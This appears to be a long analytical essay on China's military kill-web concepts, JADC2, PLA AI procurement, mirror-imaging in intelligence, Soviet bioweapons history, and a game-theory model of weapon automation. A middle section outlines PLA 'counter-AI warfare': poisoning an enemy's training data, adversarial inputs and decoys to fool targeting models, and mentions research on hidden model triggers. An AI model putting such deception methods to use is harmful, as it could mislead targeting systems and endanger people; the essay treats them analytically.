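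The Chinese authors described kill chains and kill webs as American concepts that would shape future wars, and they followed the American projects behind them. One was a US Navy air-defence system that lets a ship fire at an aircraft it can't see, using data from another aircraft. Another was Mosaic Warfare, a DARPA concept for replacing a few expensive machines with many cheaper ones that commanders can recombine like tiles. A third was Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services.

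Much of the Chinese work is mathematical or technical. Researchers set out rules for building kill webs and experimented with generating them. They modelled webs as networks, devised measures of how well a chain performs, and ran simulations to check the results. Some developed technology for connecting sensors, headquarters and weapons.

They also adapted the concept to find faults in their own armed forces. Modeling the whole chain can show, for example, that a longer-range missile's extra range is useless because nothing can track a ship that far out, a problem that a study of missiles alone could miss. The researchers hoped that such analysis would guide purchases, show which enemy headquarters and radars to strike first, and help the services work together. The concept also fit the PLA's existing theory that wars are contests between whole systems, so its researchers could accept it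 without giving up an older idea.

The Chinese attribution of kill chains to the United States is reliable. American officers did talk about kill chains, and the projects that Chinese authors name exist. By contrast, Soviet writers around 1980 credited the Americans with a "reconnaissance-strike complex" that American specialists did not recognise. The Chinese authors usually described what the PLA needed relative to American abilities, and they implied that it must complete its kill chain before the Americans complete theirs. The Russian paper *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience* similarly attributes to the PLA a fear of a "generation gap" with the American armed forces. This agreement adds only a little evidence, since the paper relies partly on American specialists such as Kania and Horowitz.

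Welch and colleagues divided the adoption of kill webs into three phases:

1. **Conceptualising.** Analysts work out what the idea means and how their own forces could use it.
2. **Developing.** The defence industry builds the technology.
3. **Deploying.** Forces use kill webs in military operations.

Most of the Chinese material belongs to the first phase. For the second phase, some evidence suggests that China's defence industry is developing and patenting the necessary technology. For the third, Welch and colleagues found discussions of simulations and a brief statement from China's defence ministry about improving kill chains in recent exercises.

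Welch and colleagues acknowledge that open journals favour concepts over working systems, and point out that statements from the Pentagon and the US Space Force suggest China has got further than its publications show. They also think the researchers' ambitions go far beyond anything the PLA has demonstrated, and both points could easily be true.

### Why a web is harder to break

Kill webs are appealing because one failed step can break a single kill chain. A strike depends on the five steps before damage assessment. If each step works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all five work about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

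A force could build a second, separate chain with its own sensors and weapons. Each chain fails 41 per cent of the time, so both fail about 17 per cent of the time and at least one succeeds about 83 per cent of the time.

It could instead connect the same ten pieces of equipment so that either option at one step works with either option at the next. A step then fails only if both of its options fail, which happens one time in a hundred, so each step works 99 per cent of the time and all five work 95 per cent of the time.

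| Arrangement | Possible routes | Success if each option works 90% of the time | Success if each option works 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 1 | 59% | 17% |
| Two separate chains | 2 | 83% | 31% |
| Two options at every step | 32 | 95% | 62% |
| Three options at every step | 243 | over 99% | 87% |

Two separate chains waste working equipment. If one loses its drone and the other loses its missile battery, the force still has a drone and a battery but can't use them together. The last column shows what might happen under enemy jamming and fire. The single chain almost collapses, while a web with two options at each step still works more often than not.

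Chinese authors make the same argument in words. According to Asia Times, Wang Chaochen and others wrote in the journal *Air & Space Defense* in 2025 that a conventional chain is vulnerable because each step depends on the one before, so losing one can break the whole sequence. They expected a web to reroute when jamming or physical damage removed a link. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reported that PLA commentary has also criticised linear kill chains on these grounds.

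The calculation depends heavily on failures being independent. Suppose every connection in the web passes through one satellite network, which an enemy disrupts one time in ten. A web with two options at every step then succeeds about 86 per cent of the time instead of 95. Adding more drones and missiles can never raise the figure above 90 per cent, because they all need the same satellites. A real web has many shared parts, including satellites, software, fuel and headquarters staff, so both its designers and anyone who wants to break it have to look for what the routes have in common.

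### A hundred thousand routes

More options also mean more decisions. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible routes from sensor to strike. An officer who spent one second on each would need nearly 28 hours to review them all, and the destroyer would have moved by then.

A sensible staff wouldn't compare every route. If the steps were independent, it could pick the best option at each one and look at only 50 in all. But the steps affect each other. The drone with the best view may send its data in a form that only two batteries can read, and one of those may be the only battery within reach of a second target. With ten targets and ten batteries, there are more than 3.6 million ways to give each battery a different target, not counting the choice of sensors.

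Software can sort through such combinations in seconds. Welch and colleagues define a kill mesh as an arrangement that requires algorithms to determine the sequence, and warn that its sequences may be less predictable than those of a chain or a web. The amount of data also encourages automation. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated account of a fictional war, algorithms scan satellite images because analysts can't process the data as fast as armed forces demand. The algorithms flag twelve sites in a month as potential targets.

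A force that borrows the idea therefore comes under pressure to automate, even if it had not planned to. An officer may still approve each strike, but the software has already discarded nearly all the alternatives, and the officer has no practical way to check whether it discarded the right ones.

This pressure comes more from wanting to strike many targets quickly than from wanting to survive damage. In the simple calculation, a web with three options at every step already succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time in good conditions, and its 243 routes are far easier to manage than 100,000. A cautious force could build a modest web like this and leave the choice of route to its officers. The Chinese researchers hope for a web that is accurate, fast and resilient, but also "self-healing" and "self-organized", which implies that it would repair and rearrange itself. Wang Chaochen and his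 co-authors also included local autonomous decision-making in their design, so that parts of the web could carry on without instructions from elsewhere.

### Chinese doubts about the American plan

JADC2 supports Joint All-Domain Operations, a broader American warfighting concept that grew out of the US Army's Multi-Domain Battle and Multi-Domain Operations. The concept's main idea is to combine strengths in several domains, such as air, sea, space and cyberspace, to make up for weakness in any one of them. This creates short periods of advantage, which the Americans call "windows of superiority".

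*Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* (Solen, 2020) examined PLA newspaper articles and one television programme, nearly all from 2017 to 2020. The writers described the American concept accurately and none attacked its logic, but most doubted that the Americans could carry it out. Mu Xiaoming, who worked at a PLA institute in Xi'an, suspected in 2017 that the US Army was promoting the idea to get money and secure its place in future joint operations. Others expected rivalry among the services to hinder it. In May 2020 two researchers from the Academy of Military Science wrote that the Americans still had a "considerably long road to travel". They expected too much data for the available bandwidth and no easy way to tell true information from false.

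The television programme argued that allies in Europe and East Asia might refuse to host the special units that the US Army was creating for such operations. The units would then have to work from American islands in the Pacific, where, according to the programme, they would be ineffective. Solen thought this was more wish than fact, but noted that China could try to make it true by damaging America's alliances.

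In a newspaper interview in November 2017, an associate professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology dismissed Multi-Domain Battle as just another name for "hybrid warfare", which he wrongly took to be a Russian concept. He thought neither had surpassed *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese officers, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui. The comparison is poor, because much of that book concerns non-military weapons such as finance and law, whereas the American concept is mainly about getting the armed services to attack together. His view was also unusual. The PLA articles that Solen read did not make this claim, and later writers on kill webs said openly that they were working with American ideas.

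American secrecy also limited what Chinese readers could learn about JADC2. They could read a great deal about its purpose but almost nothing about which aircraft would pass a target to which ship. Each American service builds its own part of JADC2, and the US Navy's part, Project Overmatch, is largely secret. According to the military news site C4ISRNET, the navy asked for about 195 million dollars for it for 2023, up from 73 million the year before. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said the navy kept the project secret because it had few unmanned systems, and therefore few ways to combine them, so it had to hide which combinations it valued most.

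### Multi-domain precision warfare

The PLA's own approach to combining its forces is multi-domain precision warfare, which the Pentagon's 2022 report on China's armed forces called its "core operational concept" and said first appeared in 2021. A network of sensors and headquarters, aided by AI, would find weak points in an enemy's military system, and the PLA would then attack them with whatever suited the target, from missiles to hacking.

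Like JADC2, the Chinese concept depends on connecting all the services, on AI that can sort large amounts of data, and on finding the best weapon for a target regardless of who owns it. *PLA Use of Multi Domain Mesh Networks* (2025), a study of the PLA's communications by the company Exovera, predicts that the networks of the Chinese army, navy and air force will merge into one, giving China an "analogue" to JADC2.

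JADC2 is a way of commanding and communicating and doesn't specify what to attack, while multi-domain precision warfare also sets priorities for targets. The most important are the parts whose loss would stop the rest of the enemy's system from working. The PLA calls this theory of victory "system destruction warfare". American forces also attack headquarters and radars, so the difference is one of emphasis.

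The difference in command is larger. American doctrine relies on "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. This matters most when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. In the PLA articles on all-domain operations that Solen read, scattered units are also meant to cooperate without waiting for orders, but computer networks and AI are supposed to make this possible. The articles contain no mention of a comparable style of command.

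In 2018 Wei Junmin proposed in a PLA newspaper that units from different services be allowed to cooperate on their own initiative only if they shared an objective and a data link, and could not get orders from above at a moment when they had to act together. A slow headquarters would not be reason enough. If the enemy had cut the links between the units as well as their links to headquarters, Wei's rule would forbid them to cooperate when they most needed to.

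PLA officers had studied mission command for years, and in April 2020 the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, reported that one army brigade had started using it. But AI may give leaders a reason to centralize command instead. Chinese leaders regard their officer corps as weak in some respects and hope that decision-support software can compensate. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) added that if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership might use AI to bypass potentially disloyal commanders. PLA Daily has promised for years that AI can't replace commanders, but in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubted that the promise could still be kept.

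Western officers tend to see Chinese centralisation as a weakness. The Royal Australian Air Force concluded from the wargame *The Coming Wave* that American forces with decentralised control could disrupt Chinese forces' plans and outpace them. But a wargame's result depends on how slowly its designers assume Chinese headquarters react, and a central headquarters with a working network and good software might assign weapons better than local commanders could. The American advantage is most likely to appear after the network has started to fail.

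### Is it a response to JADC2?

C4ISRNET reported that American officials thought a need to counter JADC2 was driving multi-domain precision warfare. The one official it quoted on the concept did not mention JADC2 in those remarks. He described a way to find weaknesses in an enemy's system and "exploit those to cause its collapse".

The chronology gives the officials' view some support, because American forces were already working on JADC2 when the Chinese concept appeared in 2021. Better evidence comes from Wu Zhonghe and Zhu Xiaoning, who had clearly read the American Multi-Domain Battle concept before they wrote about a Chinese one. They wrote a PLA newspaper article about Multi-Domain Battle in November 2017. The following April they wrote another about the PLA's own all-domain operations, urging the PLA to create and use fleeting opportunities. Solen noticed how closely this resembled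 the American "windows of superiority".

Other evidence points to an earlier origin. Kim traces the PLA's thinking about system against system to the early 1990s. On the last day of 2015, Xi Jinping ordered the army to move from regional defence to "all-domain operations", ten months before the US Army published its first paper on Multi-Domain Battle in October 2016. The Chinese word for "domain" can also mean a geographical area, so Xi may only have wanted an army that could fight anywhere. But that October, more than 400 people from the army, navy and air force colleges attended a PLA seminar on all-domain operations, which outlined roles for services other than the army. Solen thought it unlikely that the organisers were merely reacting to the Americans.

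It also seems odd that the PLA would design its main operational concept to defeat an American plan that its own analysts expected to fail. Solen found no discussion of how to counter the plan and thought the PLA was watching it calmly. He acknowledged that such discussions might be secret. His sources also end in May 2020, a year before the Pentagon says the Chinese concept appeared.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "counter", which can mean matching JADC2 or defeating it. In the magazine article *China pursues its own*, China specialists said that the PLA was doing both. Most likely, JADC2 influenced how the PLA described its network and perhaps how quickly it built one, while the aim of making an enemy's system collapse goes back to the PLA's study of the Gulf War. The officials were right that China was responding to the United States, but the response had begun long before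 JADC2 existed.

### Deceiving the enemy's AI

A force that can't or doesn't want to match an enemy's kill web can try to make it shoot at the wrong things. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the side playing the enemy fired at what it took to be artillery and appeared to destroy it. When that side began to move, the umpires stopped the exercise and announced that it had lost more than half of its firing units. The other side had used decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units to fool the attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and the attackers had revealed their positions by firing. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* gives this as an example of the PLA's "counter-AI warfare".

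The account of the exercise relies on the winning commander's explanation and doesn't show how good the losers' AI was, so it's better evidence of what the PLA wants its officers to learn than of how the trick would work against American software.

PLA Daily divided counter-AI warfare into attacks on three things:

- **Data.** Coatings and emitters can give a truck the radar image, heat or even engine vibration of a different vehicle. Troops can also put false examples into the data that an enemy's system uses.
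- **Algorithms.** Specially designed inputs exploit the weak points of a model, so that it misidentifies what it sees or wastes time on fruitless searches. Unexpected manoeuvres can also confuse a system that has learned to expect certain patterns.
- **Computing power.** Missiles or hackers can attack data centres and their connections. Electronic noise can keep an enemy's limited computers busy with meaningless signals.

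The newspaper recommended attacking all three at once.

These attacks threaten the independence between routes that makes a kill web so reliable in theory. If every route uses the same recognition software, and that software mistakes an inflatable launcher for a real one, then every route will lead to the decoy, whether the web has two routes or 100,000. The Americans could protect themselves by using several different recognition programs, though this would take more work and the programs would occasionally disagree.

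Chinese companies sell much of the equipment needed to deceive sensors. One advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Others offer camouflage against radar and infrared cameras, or electronic devices that generate false targets. In August 2023, pilots in a PLA air force drone regiment also practised telling real targets from fake ones.

The PLA expects an enemy to do the same to its AI. In an article that Defense One cites, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and absorb the biases in its training data. The newspaper called for simulations to include deception, so that officers would practise noticing and overruling bad advice. Later commentary proposed wargames in which instructors could see when officers overrode a wrong algorithm and ask them why. Armed forces have good military reason to teach this, whatever they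 think about the ethics of automation.

Imitation of the United States explains little of this. Defense One attributes the Chinese interest partly to Ukraine, where both sides use decoys because sensors cover so much of the battlefield. American agencies study the same weaknesses. DARPA has a programme on making models resist deceptive inputs, and the intelligence agencies' research arm has one on finding hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Much of the work on fooling image-recognition software is public, so the Chinese and American efforts may well have developed independently.

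### What the PLA has tried to buy

Articles show what Chinese specialists think, but purchase requests give a closer view of what the armed forces want. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from Chinese companies that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the documents with a language model, then read many of them, checking the original Chinese.

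Several requests resemble parts of a kill web. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for "multi-domain support fire and reconnaissance" over a fast, reliable "collaborative tactical cloud". Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few concerned assessing damage.

The arithmetic of the chain helps to explain this emphasis. If the PLA could track an American submarine only half the time and carry out each of the other four steps 90 per cent of the time, the chain would succeed 33 per cent of the time. A second missile battery would raise that to 36 per cent, whereas making tracking as reliable as the other steps would raise it to 59 per cent. A force that already has plenty of missiles should therefore spend its money on sensors and the software that interprets them.

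Probasco and colleagues also saw in the requests an emphasis on countering American advantages, especially at sea and in space. The PLA wanted AI to recognise submarines from their sound, combine data from several sensors to follow ships, and help torpedoes home in on their targets. It also asked for algorithms to determine the orbits of satellites and for tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications. No single request proves that the PLA had the Americans in mind, since any navy worries about submarines, but together they fit a war over Taiwan in which American submarines and satellites would be among the PLA's greatest problems.

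The PLA also wanted data links that could resist jamming and a library of algorithms for jamming other forces' links. A force that builds its own kill web also learns which parts are most damaging to lose.

Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among the requests. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The PLA seems to have used them to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. On the CNA scale, the requests belong mainly to the developing phase, and they are clearer evidence of it than the journal articles.

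These requests are imperfect evidence because they exclude anything secret and don't prove that anyone delivered a working product. The Chinese word for "target" can simply mean an object that software detects, so some requests may not have involved weapons. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by category because many covered several tasks, so "emphasis" is their judgement after reading them. That judgement is hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

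American officials think China has gone well beyond experiments. General Chance Saltzman of the US Space Force said China had launched more than 470 reconnaissance satellites that were feeding a "kill web", according to The EurAsian Times' *Chinese “Kill Web” Is Giving Sleepless Nights To American Generals*. The same article cites Pakistan, which built a kill chain from Chinese platforms and used it against India. This is evidence that Chinese equipment can work together in combat, but weaker evidence that the PLA's own services can share targets across a much larger area while American forces jam them.

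In December 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, told a defence conference that China had created its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American web for sharing targets among forces. He said that over the previous year China had been adding AI to it "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*).

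Rounds's seat on those committees gives him access to secret intelligence, so his statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But he also helps decide the American defence budget, and his audience included contractors. His claim is compatible with Nouwens's judgement in 2025 that AI-enabled command was still a distant prospect for the PLA, since a network can pass targets to missile crews without planning a battle for their generals. Rounds did not explain which Chinese forces the network connects. If it links only satellites to one branch's missile launchers, it is a fast kill chain with very good sensors, and an enemy could still break it at a single point.

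## How rivals mistake each other's intentions

Satellite photographs can show that China is building a faster targeting network, but not whether a Chinese commander would let the network's software order a strike. That depends on what the commander wants and fears. Foreign analysts seldom have good evidence about either, so they rely on assumptions, many of which come from their own country.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote a standard book on how intelligence analysts think, warned analysts against mirror-imaging, or expecting others to act as they themselves would. In one of his examples, American agencies had evidence in 1977 of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because they could see no enemy South Africa could use a bomb against. South Africa's leaders saw their position differently and built bombs.

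Ken Booth, a British strategist, traced such mistakes to ethnocentrism, the inability to see the world through another group's eyes. People who take their own culture as normal tend to assume that others reason the same way. Ethnocentrism also includes the feeling that one's own group is better than others, which leads to the opposite error of assuming that a rival lacks one's own scruples. Heuer described a related bias in which people explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's by their character. A government therefore thinks that it built its own missiles in response to a threat, but takes its rival's missiles as proof that the rival is aggressive.

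Either error can make a state copy a programme that doesn't exist. A government that would cheat on a treaty expects its rival to cheat, and so cheats itself. A government that doesn't want to cheat may still do so if it thinks its rival has no scruples. Something like this happened in the Second World War. According to *Biohazard*, the memoir of the former Soviet weapons scientist Alibek, American officials doubted the value of biological weapons until their allies warned them that Germany seemed to be building up an arsenal. The United States started its own programme in 1943, but Germany had no offensive programme, as Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

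Analysts who make either error can also miss real developments. Mirror-imaging led analysts to dismiss the South African site and miss a weapons programme. An analyst who is sure that a rival's officers are reckless could miss their work on safety, such as the PLA's proposals to train officers to overrule bad advice from software.

A rival may encourage the fear deliberately. In the late 1970s Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, thought the Soviet Union would probably use chemical weapons in a war even if NATO did not. Zilinskas attributes some of the American alarm to Soviet deception, which exaggerated what Soviet forces could do. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet planner, said after the Cold War that the Soviet Union had kept chemical weapons only for retaliation, and had matched every American type because Moscow could not concede superiority. He had an obvious reason to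 describe his side as defensive, but his account would explain the deception, since a country that thinks it is weaker gains by looking stronger.

### The germ programme that Moscow thought it was matching

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Workers destroyed the stocks over the next few years while American and foreign reporters watched, and most of the main laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, was converted to cancer research. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The two superpowers removed both provisions, so neither had a reliable way to check on the other (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

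The Soviet leadership had already approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. Soviet scientists began to genetically engineer bacteria and viruses to defeat vaccines and antibiotics. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, at least seven or eight of which could produce thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. More than 60,000 people worked in it by the late 1980s, according to *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek's 1998 statement to the US Congress. Before defecting in 1992, Alibek had been deputy head of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that ran over half of the programme.

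"We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek wrote. He received his army commission only around 1975, so he must have heard this from older colleagues, but other evidence supports it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited Fort Detrick and complained that his tour had been superficial. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings where officers said the Americans were still making germ weapons.

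The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, attributed the Soviets' certainty that the Americans were cheating to mirror-imaging, since the Soviets would have cheated themselves. Alibek's memoir supports this explanation. After 1969 a small army medical institute at Fort Detrick worked on defences against germ weapons, and it grew every year. Biopreparat hid weapons work behind civilian research, so its managers concluded that the American institute was also hiding weapons work.

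They had some grounds for suspicion. American newspapers and congressional hearings aired claims that the CIA had kept biological weapons, and in 1975 a Senate committee found that a CIA scientist had kept a few grams of shellfish poison instead of destroying it. This breached Nixon's order but fell far short of a weapons programme.

The Soviets were able to check their suspicions in December 1991, when Alibek and twelve other scientists, officers and diplomats toured four American sites. Before they left Moscow, a military intelligence officer showed them surveillance photographs in which a round building at Fort Detrick looked like a chamber for testing weapons. There the visitors found a heap of greyish powder. Their hosts said it was road salt, and a colonel tasted it to make sure. One visitor pulled tiles from a laboratory ceiling. At Pine Bluff, a former weapons plant in Arkansas, another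 colonel climbed a water tower to find out what it really was.

Charles Bailey, deputy commander of the institute at Fort Detrick, prepared for the Soviet visit by having some of his managers play sceptical visitors while others practised answering them. Role-playing is a sensible way to learn how a rival sees things, but here it may have backfired. Alibek, who had directed Biopreparat's concealment efforts since 1988, found the Americans' easy, friendly answers suspicious because he knew how thoroughly his own technicians had rehearsed theirs.

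Dust, rusty doors and an abandoned notebook from 1973 eventually persuaded him that the Americans had stopped making biological weapons. Fort Detrick also had only two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet programme. The officers in the delegation still disagreed. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, had asked the delegation to bring back evidence of American weapons. He sent its report to the Kremlin with a summary claiming that the visit had proved they existed.

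### How much the American deception mattered

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon announced the end of the offensive programme, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States had secretly kept it. Leitenberg reports that the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and that the operation ended by the middle of the year. The deception was hard to undo because, as Wellerstein suggested, the Soviets were unlikely to believe a message admitting that the earlier ones were invented.

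The dates fit the idea that the deception caused the Soviet expansion, since the false messages stopped only months before the leadership's decision. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff raised the question in his magazine article *Polyakov's Run* (2000), suggesting that American intelligence might have been too clever when it deceived the Soviets. Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the false stories may have contributed to the expansion, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

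By 2014 Leitenberg, who had interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision. He also noted that the Central Committee papers available to scholars never mention the American messages, and that Soviet intelligence never seems to have located an American weapons site. The interviews are the better evidence. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision, so the absence of an old intelligence report is not surprising. The records from 1971 are still secret.

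Moscow had been following and reacting to a real American programme for years before anyone sent the false messages that it was continuing. Garthoff found a reference to a decree of August 1967 in which the Soviet leadership ordered preparations to match a large American chemical and biological programme. The Soviets copied a good deal from that programme, including designs for small germ bombs that the Pentagon had carelessly published. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one that the Americans had begun before 1969.

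Domestic ambition could explain the expansion without any deception. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind because Stalin and his successor had favoured the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and well-connected biochemist, wanted money to catch up. Several former weapons scientists believed he cared little about germ weapons. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody in the leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Claims of an American programme, true or not, would have helped him argue for funding.

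The most senior Soviet officials may never have believed that the United States was still running a biological weapons programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the Americans had stopped, and may not have told their subordinates. Alibek came to suspect the same, reasoning that such good intelligence services would have found an American programme if one existed. Both views are guesses. If they are right, mirror-imaging is a better explanation for why thousands of scientists and officers believed the story than for why the leadership funded the Soviet programme.

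The Americans didn't grasp the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme until a laboratory director defected to Britain in October 1989. Soviet secrecy is the main reason, but Alibek suggested another reason why the Americans knew little about the programme's early history. He thought they had always doubted that germ weapons were much use, so they had not been curious about whether anyone else was making them.

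### Would China take people out of the decision?

American officials have often predicted that China will let machines decide when to use force. In a December 2015 speech, Robert Work, the main architect of the Third Offset, argued more generally that authoritarian governments will naturally drift towards full automation because they don't trust their people. As evidence, he cited the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, which he described as a plan for a completely automated system.

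This inference rests on a type of government and one Soviet plan, and it is weak evidence about the PLA. A leadership that distrusts its officers might welcome obedient software, but it might be just as nervous about a machine whose reasoning it can't follow.

In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, warned that Chinese companies were selling drones in the Middle East that they advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out targeted strikes. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, thought he was probably referring to a drone from the company Ziyan. Advertisements reflect what a company thinks its customers want to hear, so they are poor evidence of what a drone can do or how the PLA would use it.

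Kania had better reasons to worry that the PLA might field unreliable weapons in its hurry to overtake the United States. The PLA had no known equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons and had published nothing about how it tested such weapons. Its official 2011 dictionary already defined an "AI weapon" as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. But she also found that some Chinese military scientists had begun to debate safety, law and ethics.

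Many Chinese officers write as though they want people to stay in charge. The articles in the PLA's official media that Dahm read in 2020 insisted that people would still plan and start wars, and warned against the "anthropomorphization of weapons and the weaponization of humans". But one would expect official newspapers to print reassuring principles. China's diplomatic statements don't settle the matter either, because they leave room for most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces are developing.

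The technical journals are more revealing because contributors explain what could go wrong. Bresnick found that Chinese specialists had little trust in the AI of the early 2020s. They described it as "weak", meaning it could manage narrow tasks with clear rules but could not reason about abstract ideas. Some pointed out that it couldn't tell a soldier from a civilian. Others worried that commanders would either reject advice nobody could explain or accept it too readily because it came from a computer. One article warned against using such systems in nuclear command or early warning.

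The articles give concrete reasons for this distrust:

- **Too little experience.** Without a recent war to draw on, China has almost no combat data from which its systems could learn. Exercises are smaller and less intense than war.
- **Poor records.** Specialists at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the armed forces keep some data on paper and seldom digitise it, so other units can't train their systems on it.
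- **Deceptive data.** Even data from a real battle would be hard to label. If an enemy uses decoys, nobody may know afterwards whether the "launcher" in an image was real.
- **Limited tests.** Engineers can't test an autonomous weapon in every situation that it might meet, and the tests themselves can be dangerous.

Designers in any country who had to train software to identify an American warship would find most of these problems familiar. Bresnick noted that the Pentagon had similar doubts about its own systems.

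He presented the Chinese doubts as a correction to some American accounts of how China views military AI, such as the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence. The correction is fair, within limits, because specialists who fear that untrustworthy AI could start a war, kill civilians or fire on their own troops are not eager to hand it every decision.

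Most of the Chinese writers' objections to autonomous weapons concern reliability, which can improve. Someone who opposes a weapon because it misidentifies targets may support it once it identifies them better than a tired officer does. The writers mostly favoured developing these weapons despite the risks, since they saw them as China's best chance of winning a future war. Some wanted to give drones more autonomy because jamming could cut their links to an operator, which is also one reason American engineers want it.

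The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that Chinese officers would readily remove people from decisions. It does not show whether they would do so under pressure, for instance if they believed American forces already had.

### Two countries that both think they are behind

The Chinese military writers Dahm studied believed that the United States meant to dominate military AI. As proof they cited the Pentagon's AI strategy, its new joint centre for AI, American calls for allies to unite against Chinese AI development, and the findings of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission's job was to persuade Washington to act, but Chinese newspapers used its findings as evidence that China must hurry. Bresnick cited a later report by the commission as an example of the American view that Chinese officers have few doubts about AI.

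American officials have said openly that they want to stay ahead in military AI, but it would be a mistake to infer that the Pentagon is willing to field systems it doesn't trust.

Most of the Chinese specialists whom Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead. Authors from a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that, compared with other military powers, China's military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considered an exaggeration. Dahm had found the same opinion among all the military scholars he cited, and China's 2019 defence white paper warned of a growing technological "generation gap". Bresnick called the Chinese view an "inverse anxiety", and the American mood was just as gloomy. In 2021 a former Pentagon software chief said the United States had already lost the AI fight to China.

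Each country's fear of falling behind can be partly justified, because the two may lag in different things. An American official may envy how quickly Chinese factories build drones, while a Chinese engineer envies American sensors and combat experience. But the comparison is also skewed, because each side knows its own problems better than the other's. Pentagon officials know about their own failed tests, late software and budget disputes, but from China they see mostly parades, patents and satellite launches. PLA officers know which of their records are still on paper, but they read about American systems in press releases.

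People on both sides also have reasons to sound worried. In Washington, a warning about China can bring in money from Congress. In Beijing, an author who writes that the Americans are ahead can ask for better equipment without openly criticising the PLA. Readers at home may discount these warnings as bids for money or equipment, but foreign readers are likely to take them more literally. A Chinese officer, for example, might read an American demand for faster AI adoption as a plan. If he then publishes a call for a faster Chinese response and an American analyst translates it, the next warning in Washington might cite it.

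A country that is ahead has time for another year of testing, but if two rivals both think they're behind, both may cut their tests short. It's hard to say how often this has happened, because armed forces seldom publish their reasons for fielding something early. Chinese writers may have become more confident since 2022, when Bresnick's collection of articles ended, but the American anxiety has lasted, as Senator Rounds's remarks in December 2026 show.

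### When restraint stops paying

A simple calculation shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can turn two cautious countries into reckless ones. Suppose that Northland and Southland both have missile batteries on their coasts. Each can practise restraint, which means that an officer approves every launch, or it can automate, which means that software launches missiles by itself. They decide at the same time, and neither can see what the other has chosen. These are the results for Northland, where a higher number is better:

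| | Southland restrains | Southland automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Northland automates** | 3 | 2 |

Southland ranks the outcomes the same way. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, because automated batteries might start a war by accident. Being the only one to automate gives a country a speed advantage but keeps some of that danger, so it is worth 3. The worst outcome for either country is to rely on officers while the other side's missiles launch in seconds.

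Northland's choice depends on *p*, the chance that Southland automates. If Northland restrains, it gets 4 when Southland also restrains and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 4*p*. If it automates, its expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Restraint is better when 4 − 4*p* is greater than 3 − *p*, or when *p* is below one third.

Suppose that Northland's intelligence service has studied Southland well and puts the chance that it will automate at 20 per cent. At that estimate, restraint is clearly the better choice for Northland. But the chief planner remembers that half the generals in his own headquarters wanted to automate. He reckons that Northland itself was 50 per cent likely to do it, and sees no reason why Southland should be so different. He averages the two figures to get 35 per cent, which is just above the level at which automating becomes the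 better choice. A colleague who thinks that Southland has no scruples might say 60.

| How Northland estimates Southland | Chance that Southland automates | Value of restraint | Value of automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the evidence | 20% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| By adding its own temptation | 35% | 2.6 | 2.65 |
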